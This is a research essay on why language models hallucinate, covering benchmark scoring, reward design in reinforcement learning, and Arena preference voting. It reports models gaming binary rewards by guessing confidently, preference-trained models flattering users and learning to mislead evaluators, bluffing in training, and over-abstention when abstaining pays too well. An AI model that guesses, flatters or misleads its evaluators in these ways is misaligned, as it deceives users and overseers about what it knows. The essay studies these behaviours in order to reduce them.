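*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and skips those it is not confident about. When a developer reports only the share of correct answers, even a test designed to detect guessing can reward it.

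This helps to explain the slow uptake of hallucination benchmarks that the 2025 AI Index noted. Several such benchmarks existed by then, some with leaderboards of their own, but Kalai and colleagues found little research on why developers did not adopt them. Their own explanation is that the other tests outweigh them. Suppose a company judges its models by their average score on ten benchmarks. A more cautious setting raises the score on the one hallucination test by 20 points and lowers the other nine by 3 points each. The average falls by 0.7 points, and the company rejects the setting even though it counts hallucination as much as anything else on the list. (The numbers are invented.)

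The imbalance is easy to see in published results. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's announcements have included results for GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified, IFEval, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam. The 2025 AI Index included results for six of the ten benchmarks in their review.

Developers do publish error rates, but often in less prominent places, such as the system card, a technical document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it and what it found. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards for the error rates of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 for the "net score". A buyer who reads these documents can learn something about hallucination that a headline accuracy figure leaves out. However, a handful of documents from three companies cannot show how common either practice is.

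### When only one of two developers abstains

Some commentators blame competition. In June 2025, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* reported that AI companies could do more to limit hallucination but were putting speed and scale first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames the delay in dealing with the problem on the urge to beat rivals. Neither explains why a more reliable product would fail to win customers. One reason may be that customers can't tell it is more reliable.

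The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two developers have equally knowledgeable models and compete for 100 buyers, who see only an accuracy leaderboard. If both models guess when unsure, they tie and each developer gets 50 buyers. If one guesses and the other abstains, the guesser ranks higher and its developer gets 70. If both abstain, the reputation of chatbots improves, which attracts 20 more buyers, and each developer gets 60.

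| | B's model guesses | B's model abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **A's model guesses** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 70, B gets 30 |
| **A's model abstains when unsure** | A gets 30, B gets 70 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

A gets more buyers by guessing, whether B guesses (50 instead of 30) or abstains (70 instead of 60). B faces the same choice, so both guess and get 50 buyers each, although they would get 60 each if both abstained. A developer that starts abstaining while the other still guesses loses 20 buyers, so good intentions are not enough to change the outcome.

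Economists study a similar problem, in which an employer can measure only part of a job. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' exam results, teachers have a reason to move time from curiosity and good habits, which nobody measures, to exam practice. The stronger the reward, the more the rest of the job suffers. The school can measure more of the job or weaken the reward. Similarly, test organisers can count errors as well as right answers, or buyers can give accuracy less weight. Adding one hallucination benchmark to a long list of accuracy tests is like adding a very small bonus for good habits. The comparison is imperfect because raising accuracy and reducing errors do not always compete. A model that knows more will usually give more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

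The result in the table depends heavily on the assumption that buyers see only accuracy. Suppose instead that some of the 100 buyers check for errors and choose the model that makes fewer, while the rest still follow the leaderboard. If 10 buyers check, a developer that abstains while the other guesses gets those 10 and 30% of the other 90, or 37 in all, which is still fewer than the 50 it would get by guessing. If at least 29 check, a developer does better by abstaining even when the other guesses. If between 15 and 28 check, each developer does best by copying the other, so both could end up guessing or both could end up abstaining. An agreement between them, or a change to the scoring rule, could then move them from guessing to abstaining, and neither would have a reason to go back.

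It is unknown how many real buyers are like this. Before signing a contract, a bank or hospital can test several models on its own questions and count the false answers. Some published tests, such as AA-Omniscience, now also report errors separately. Individual subscribers are less likely to check and may never notice a fluent false statement. The pressure to guess is therefore probably weaker in products for organisations that test what they buy.

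The illustration also assumes that the two models are equally good, so any loss of accuracy decides which one ranks higher. The four models in the *Nature* experiment were not all equally accurate. With the fix, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 61%, still well above the 49% that GPT-5 and Grok 4 achieved without it, so Google could have adopted the fix on its own and kept first place. If only Grok 4 had used the fix, it would have fallen from a tie with GPT-5 to last place, just below Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rankings therefore discourage abstention most when models have similar scores, and a developer with a clear lead has less of an excuse for passing over the fix.

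### The commercial case against abstention

Wei Xing argues that customers are the obstacle, in an essay for The Conversation that Live Science republished as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing says users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. On this view, better leaderboards would not help much, because developers would still be selling to people who prefer a guess.

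Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on Kalai and colleagues' analysis of uncertain facts in training data, but the analysis doesn't support that figure. The 20% in its birthday example is hypothetical and concerns base models, not how many questions a finished chatbot would have to decline. The *Nature* experiment is a better comparison, and its fix left between 30% and 49% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. But SimpleQA tests difficult facts, whereas many people ask a chatbot to improve a letter or explain an idea, which seldom requires a fact the model lacks.

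Xing's evidence about users comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People engaged less with its display when it flagged uncertain measurements than when it showed confident readings, even if those readings later proved inaccurate. Xing gives no figures, and people glancing at an air-quality display may behave differently from people relying on a chatbot for an answer. Controlled experiments on reactions to AI systems are a better guide. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts the opposite, that a ChatGPT which either told the truth or admitted ignorance would be enormously valuable, but it has no customer data either.

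Xing's second objection is cost. A model that produces several answers and estimates its confidence in them needs more computation than one that answers straight away, and the added expense would be noticeable for a company that handles millions of queries a day. Asking users to clarify their questions would add to that expense. Cheaper chips would not remove the difference, because they would make guessing cheaper too.

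The fix in the *Nature* experiment at least doubles the computation, because it requires two answers and a judgement instead of one answer. Based on the costs in *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, the two answers and the judgement cost roughly 0.7 cents per question for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 cents for Grok 4. Much of that is the cost of the reasoning these models do before they answer. A few cents per question is a lot for a free chatbot, but very little for a law firm checking a precedent.

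Some methods of getting a model to abstain don't require two extra calls on every query. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions on its first attempt, with no second answer to compare. On the web page that accompanied the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. They also reject the idea, later repeated in Xing's essay, that hallucinations are inevitable. Developers may still have to spend more on training to get a model that abstains well.

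Xing makes an exception for uses such as medical diagnosis, financial trading and supply chain management, where the harm from a hallucination can far outweigh the expense of the extra computation. Xing thinks the proposed remedies are viable and even necessary there. These uses matter most for reliance on AI. The commercial argument therefore gives developers a reason to offer separate products or settings to people who want a quick suggestion and people who need a dependable answer, but it is a weak reason to rank both kinds of product by a score that doesn't penalize errors.

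### Developers that accepted lower accuracy

Claude Opus 4.5 is evidence that a company can put a cautious model on the market. It left about a third of SimpleQA unanswered without the fix or any instruction about scoring. This caution lowered its accuracy, which rose from 37% to 46% when the question stated that only right answers counted. That difference is almost as large as the 10 points that Gemini 3 Pro lost with the fix. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released despite its low accuracy on the same test, abstained far more often. Both models left more than Xing's 30% of these questions unanswered, although the experiment did not measure how customers reacted.

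Neither company necessarily gave up much in the rankings that matter to it. Claude Opus 4.5 would still have ranked last of the four with an accuracy of 46%. SimpleQA is also only one test, and a company might accept a low score there if its model does well at programming. A developer knowingly giving up first place on a prominent leaderboard to reduce errors would be stronger evidence, but Kalai and colleagues report no such case.

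OpenAI's published policy also favors the caution seen in GPT-5-mini, since its Model Spec ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. But the policy doesn't specify how much caution, because any penalty above zero for a wrong answer, however small, fits that ranking. With a penalty of 0.01, a model should answer whenever it has more than about a 1% chance of being right, which in practice means guessing almost every time.

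Anthropic's net score is more definite, since it subtracts one point for each wrong answer. In the *Nature* experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 came last by accuracy on the bare question but second by net score. It scored 0.07, far behind Gemini 3 Pro (0.43) and ahead of GPT-5 (0.05) and Grok 4 (0.02). The gaps between the lower three are small, and the experiment was not designed to compare companies. But the change of order shows that publicising a net score can suit a developer's commercial interests if its models abstain, just as publicising accuracy can if they guess.

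## How training rewards carry the scoring into the model

Leaderboards compare existing models, but developers also use the same kind of scoring to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a question with a known answer, a program checks the attempt, and the result becomes the reward. The reward usually follows binary scoring. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning have used such rewards.

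Sometimes the training questions come from a benchmark. DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems for this sort of training, includes problems from Omni-MATH, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. Training on these problems rewards the model directly under the benchmark's scoring rule. But any set of questions marked right or wrong gives the model the same incentive.

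### One training update

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. It then adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

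Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday eight times. It gives the right date once, wrong dates four times and "I don't know" three times. Under binary scoring, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. If each wrong answer instead scores −1, the average is −0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.70.

| Answer | Number | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
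|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.98 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.54 |

With the binary reward, an invented date and an admission of ignorance have the same advantage, −0.38. The one lucky guess raises the average advantage of the five attempts to +0.23, so the update favours attempting an answer. With the three-way reward, the attempts average −0.32 and the abstentions +0.54, so the update favours abstaining. This is the right behaviour to favour here, because with a penalty of 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and just one of the five attempts was right.

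If none of the eight answers is right, the binary reward is zero for all of them and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, no matter how many dates it made up. The three-way reward still favours abstention in such a group. But neither reward can reinforce abstention if the model always guesses, so researchers who train models to abstain often add an instruction to each question that permits "I don't know".

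### Training with binary rewards

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. Their binary reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. Their three-way reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other question sets, with no documents for the model to consult. The abstention figures are the remainder after right and wrong answers.

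| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None beyond the released model | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

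Binary training produced the highest accuracy and the highest error rate in both models, and almost eliminated abstention. An accuracy leaderboard would therefore rank the binary-trained version of each model first.

Binary rewards can reduce errors when the model is given documents along with the questions. In that setting, Wei and colleagues found that binary training raised Llama's average accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered its error rate from 54.1% to 47.7%. The model almost stopped abstaining, but its correct answers increased enough that errors still fell. Binary training does harm when the model lacks the answer. On a set of difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the binary-trained model gave a false answer nearly every time, while the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of them.

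Other experiments use unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) took problems from DeepScaleR and had another model remove or blur essential information. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the solver must identify it from the average of the rest. Without the information that the numbers start at 1, the problem has no single solution. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were eighteen numbers and answered 37.

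Shi and colleagues trained four open models on the intact problems with an algorithm other than GRPO. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models abstained at most 1% of the time after training.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had false premises, some left out a necessary detail, and some concerned things nobody knows. The paper compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training emphasised.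 But developers had trained both reasoning models largely to imitate other models' written reasoning, so the comparison is better evidence about reasoning training in general than about binary rewards.

The same study includes a better test of the reward, using Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most situations during supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers. It then got worse during RLVR. This happened in both an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version. However, the RLVR stage changed the training data as well as the reward.

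Work published in 2026 mostly agrees, but some of it repeats earlier findings. *KARL* (2026) states that standard RLVR tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain, citing two 2025 papers. Ravikumar reports no new experiments either, and the 24% figure in that paper is Kirichenko's, so it is not an additional independent result. Ravikumar also relies on a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, in which training on school mathematics without tools made models more likely to call software tools that were not available. That would be a case of a guessing habit spreading to a different task. For theoretical support, Ravikumar cites a 2024 proof by Bastounis and colleagues about idealised systems that answer every paraphrase of a question consistently, but does not claim that present language models meet its conditions.

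### Rewards that allow for abstention

In the *TruthRL* experiment, Llama's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the binary reward, but its error rate was 42.8 points lower. Qwen's accuracy was 10 points lower and its error rate 57.7 points lower. The three-way reward left Llama only about one point less accurate than the released model. The benefit extended beyond the training questions, since three of the four tests in the averages came from other datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A supervised method that taught the model to say "I don't know" to selected questions generalized much less well. The model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and got 2.4% right.

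Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, while keeping the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. To maximize its expected reward, a model should answer when its confidence is above 25%, 50% or 75% for abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with documents supplied. Accuracy is again the share of questions left after subtracting wrong answers and abstentions.

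| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for every right one lost. The next increase removed fewer wrong answers than right ones, so it makes sense only where wrong answers do considerably more harm than right answers do good. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

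Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, adjusted the penalty for errors instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the error penalty that earlier sections called L. On competition mathematics, the Qwen3.5-4B model trained with no penalty was right about 88.6% of the time and wrong 11.4%. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 6.25% and accuracy to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. That model is the better choice if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but its frequent abstentions would be annoying for most homework.

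The effect was sharper on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training a smaller model with a penalty of 1 cut its errors from about 15% to below 2%. The model abstained on roughly 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart. Its overall accuracy was 77.5%, compared with about 84% for the model trained without a penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues report that the trade-off also held on medical questions, including a test set the model had not trained on.

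This kind of training can make a model abstain too often. With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of even the easy puzzles for part of training and then recovered, so a developer who stopped during that phase would have had a useless model. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model to follow whatever penalty its prompt stated, as open-rubric tests require. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and did not match the models trained for a single penalty.

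### When abstention pays too well

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked for the point at which a model switches from answering to abstaining. They trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with a reward for each right answer and a smaller one for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered. A simple calculation predicts that it should keep answering as long as 70% of the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for abstaining. No run that met this condition collapsed into abstention, which they define as answering at most 20% of the test problems. When they set the reward for abstaining high enough, every run collapsed. Since the model could solve about 70% of the problems, it must then have been declining many that it could have solved.

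The outcome of training depends on both the reward formula and how the model's skill changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this with puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Training rewarded the claim "it follows" even without a valid proof, so the model could safely bluff by making it. When the conclusion did not follow, the honest answer earned a reward only if a checker accepted the model's supporting work. They compared this with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate.

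The checker and the lottery offered equal reward at the start. With the rewards set slightly in favour of bluffing, all four runs with the checker first slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest answers on 68% to 85% of such puzzles. All the runs with the lottery collapsed. Only the checker rewarded better work, so honest answers brought more reward as the model improved.

This suggests training in two stages, with large rewards for honest attempts at first and smaller ones once the model has become good at them. On harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest under a smaller reward, while the same model fell to between 4% and 15% when trained with that reward from the start. But rewards can also be too large. In a related task, two models checked computer programs for bugs. When the reward for reporting a bug was about three times what the simple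 calculation required, the models classified only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A developer can also let the model answer every question and make the reward depend on its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues had a model give a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with each answer. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². A model that states 90% confidence therefore gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

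If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Not every formula that rewards honest confidence also rewards choosing the likeliest answer. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, a model can score better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

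Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The binary reward produced an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while the confidence reward produced 62.1% and 0.03. On six datasets from outside the training domain, binary training made the model's confidence less trustworthy, raising the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Training with the confidence reward lowered it to 0.21 and gave slightly higher accuracy than the binary reward.

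None of this reduced the number of wrong answers, because the model still answered every question. Its error rate on the training task was 37.9%, compared with 37.0% under the binary reward. A guess with a 1% chance of being right still has a small positive expected reward if the model reports its confidence as 1%. Users benefit only if the product shows them the confidence or withholds answers below some confidence threshold. Even then, the confidence figures were a rough guide, since a right answer received a higher figure than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In their own comparison on mathematics, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained this way did as well as theirs when errors carried no penalty, but worse when errors were penalized.

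An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, based the reward on agreement between answers, which Kalai and colleagues also used in their two-answer fix. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". A program then groups answers with the same meaning. The model earns a point for "sure" if the answer's group contains at least five of the ten answers, and for "unsure" if it contains fewer. It earns separate rewards for being right and for following the format. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention.

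On three datasets outside the training domain, this method beat six alternatives on a combined score for answering what the original model knew and abstaining on the rest. But Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 61.7% on one dataset, from 65.3% to 52.4% on another and from 37.1% to 21.7% on the third. An and Xu report combined scores but not error rates, so it is unclear how many false answers the method avoided. Like the two-answer fix, it treats a mistake as knowledge if the model repeats it often enough.

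### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

Some methods teach a model to recognise a faulty question but not to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after standard training. Its accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

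This scheme still gave abstaining on a difficult but answerable problem the same zero as a wrong answer, so the incentive to guess remained. *Abstain-R1* (2026) strengthens that incentive. On answerable questions, it deducts a point for "I don't know" and gives zero for a wrong answer, to discourage the model from giving up too easily. On unanswerable questions, it gives 0.3 for abstaining and 1 if the model also explains correctly what is wrong with the question. This training encourages a model to point out when a question lacks information, but still to guess when it can't recall a fact.

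The evidence that such training carries over to other subjects is also weaker than it looks. After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that had started to refuse almost every factual question would have scored the same.

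### Whether models know what they do not know

Models may instead guess because they cannot reliably tell when they don't know something. Kirichenko and colleagues lean towards this view. They found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. A prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped but, in their view, did not fix the underlying weakness. If they are right, a better reward would do little to reduce guessing.

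Several results suggest that models contain information that their answers don't reflect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. Some of that doubt may be habit, since the developers of one of these models had encouraged it to keep second-guessing itself. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal values, before reinforcement learning. On one set of puzzles, the probe could still read the true answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing.

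*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that after binary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answers separated them correctly 72% of the time on the training task and 60% on other tasks, so the model still carried some information about its own reliability that it did not express. But 60% is not far above chance, and a linear probe of the model's final layer did even worse. These models seem to carry only limited information of this kind, so a better reward can recover only part of the missing caution.

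Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose another cause, which is that a model may know the relevant facts but follow a strong association learned in pretraining. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. In a second test, on everyday choices with a tempting wrong option, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

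These are forced choices, often designed around a trap, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The accompanying theory assumes that details in the prompt do not change the model's relative preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Still, the experiments identify errors that a reward for abstaining might not prevent, because a model that confidently picks the wrong scientist is unlikely to say "I don't know". Penalties for errors could help if they trained the model to check the deciding fact, but Hu and colleagues did not test that.

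Neither explanation alone can account for the *TruthRL* result. The two versions of each model started with the same knowledge and associations and trained on the same questions. One abstained on roughly half or more of the test questions and the other on almost none, because their rewards were different.

### What is unknown about commercial models

The experiments that changed the reward used open models with about one to eight billion parameters, usually trained on a single type of question. Commercial models are generally much larger, and their post-training combines several kinds of reward. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed enough about these rewards for outsiders to say how wrong answers are scored compared with abstentions, or how much weight questions with checkable answers receive.

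Researchers cannot tell how a model was rewarded from its finished behaviour either. GPT-5-mini abstained on SimpleQA far more often than o4-mini, another OpenAI model. OpenAI may have changed its reward between the two, but adding examples of good abstentions to supervised fine-tuning could have had a similar effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, abstention did not consistently fall as it had in the open models, and they could not examine the system to find out why. If a company released copies of a model from before and after each training stage, as the developers of Tülu 3 did, researchers could at least see at which stages abstention rises or falls.

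## How rankings by human vote favour confident answers

Much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a better opening paragraph, has no reference answer for a program to check against, so developers and leaderboard operators also ask people which of two answers they prefer. The best-known ranking of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes by June and revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. It also sells evaluations to AI laboratories, whose models it ranks.

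### From votes to a rating

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't simply favour a brand they like.

A plain average of win rates would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rate sports teams. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give it in this form:

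P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

Each ξ is one model's strength, and the fitted values are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, with no ties. The formula puts A ahead by ln(64/36), or about 0.58, which is roughly 100 points on Arena's published scale. If B beats C just as often, A's lead over C is twice as large, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly.

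The fit uses only which models met and which one won. A false answer therefore lowers a model's rating only if it loses votes.

### What voters notice

Whether a model gains by answering when unsure depends on how often voters spot errors. Suppose one model attempts a question and its rival says "I don't know". Voters prefer any answer to none unless they recognise it as false, and they recognise a share c of false answers. If the first model's answer has probability p of being right, it wins with probability 1 − c(1 − p). If it also abstains, the two models tie, which counts as half a win. The first model therefore does better by answering when p is above 1 − 1/(2c), the same threshold as under an error penalty of L = 2c − 1.

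| False answers that voters recognise (c) | Equivalent error penalty (L) | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | −0.6 | Answering always pays |

Voting discourages guessing more than binary scoring does if voters catch more than half of the false answers. If they catch fewer than half, a false answer does better on average than an abstention, so voting encourages guessing more than binary scoring does. This comparison simplifies real votes, in which some people reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, and the rival model usually gives an answer of its own.

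Chiang and colleagues tested how well voters judge by having Berkeley graduate students re-examine 160 battles. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other somewhat more often, 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

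Careful checking also widened the stronger model's lead. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of these battles, while the two students preferred it in 89% and 87%. The votes still picked the right winner overall, and Chiang and colleagues conclude from the agreement rates that the votes are of decent quality. But these battles were between unevenly matched models from 2023, and the agreement rates don't measure what share of false answers voters caught. The leading models of 2026 are closer in ability, and their mistakes may be harder to spot.

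### Length, formatting and tone

Voters can judge an answer's appearance without checking anything. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added four style features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, much as each model does, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that the fit attributes to length. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

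Length had by far the largest effect. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first.

Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each response. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a lead of about 100 points. They beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers, which the classifier's instructions describe as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every other tone except mildly negative. (Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.)

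These are correlations, as the posts acknowledge. A longer answer may win because it contains a better explanation, and a model that writes in a cheerful tone may also be more capable. A positive tone also isn't the same as confidence, since a friendly answer can include doubts. The findings are good evidence that votes are correlated with style, but they don't show that the preferred answers were less accurate.

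The way Arena presents a battle also affects the votes. In 2026 the company began turning some ordinary chats into battles, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in those votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena knew where each answer had appeared and who had made each model, so it was able to add terms to the fit to remove both effects. Correcting for false claims is harder because somebody has to find them first.

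### Reward models learn the same preferences

Developers also use human preferences in post-training. They collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. During reinforcement learning, the reward model's score replaces an automatic check.

Reward models usually use the same Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength for each answer instead of each chatbot. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the formula suits reward models less naturally than it suits an arena, where the same chatbots are compared repeatedly.

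If people prefer agreement to accuracy, a reward model can learn the same preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistaken belief above a correct one. In existing preference data, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. Raters have therefore been partly rewarding sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality.

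*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) came closest to measuring the effect on truth. Wen and colleagues trained models on human-preference rewards and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Users could therefore be worse off even if the models made no more errors, because users caught fewer of them.

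A benchmark score and a rater's preference are different signals, and a model trained only on preferences could become overconfident without ever being graded on a benchmark. Explanations of overconfidence sometimes conflate the two. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes overconfidence in preference-trained models to benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading.

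Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records the July launch of AutoEvals, which ranks chatbots with reward models built from millions of users' votes. This is quicker than waiting for new votes, but a reward model trained on the votes of people who miss factual errors is unlikely to learn to catch them. Chatbots used as judges have a different bias. Arena (2026) found that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

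### How people react to "I'm not sure"

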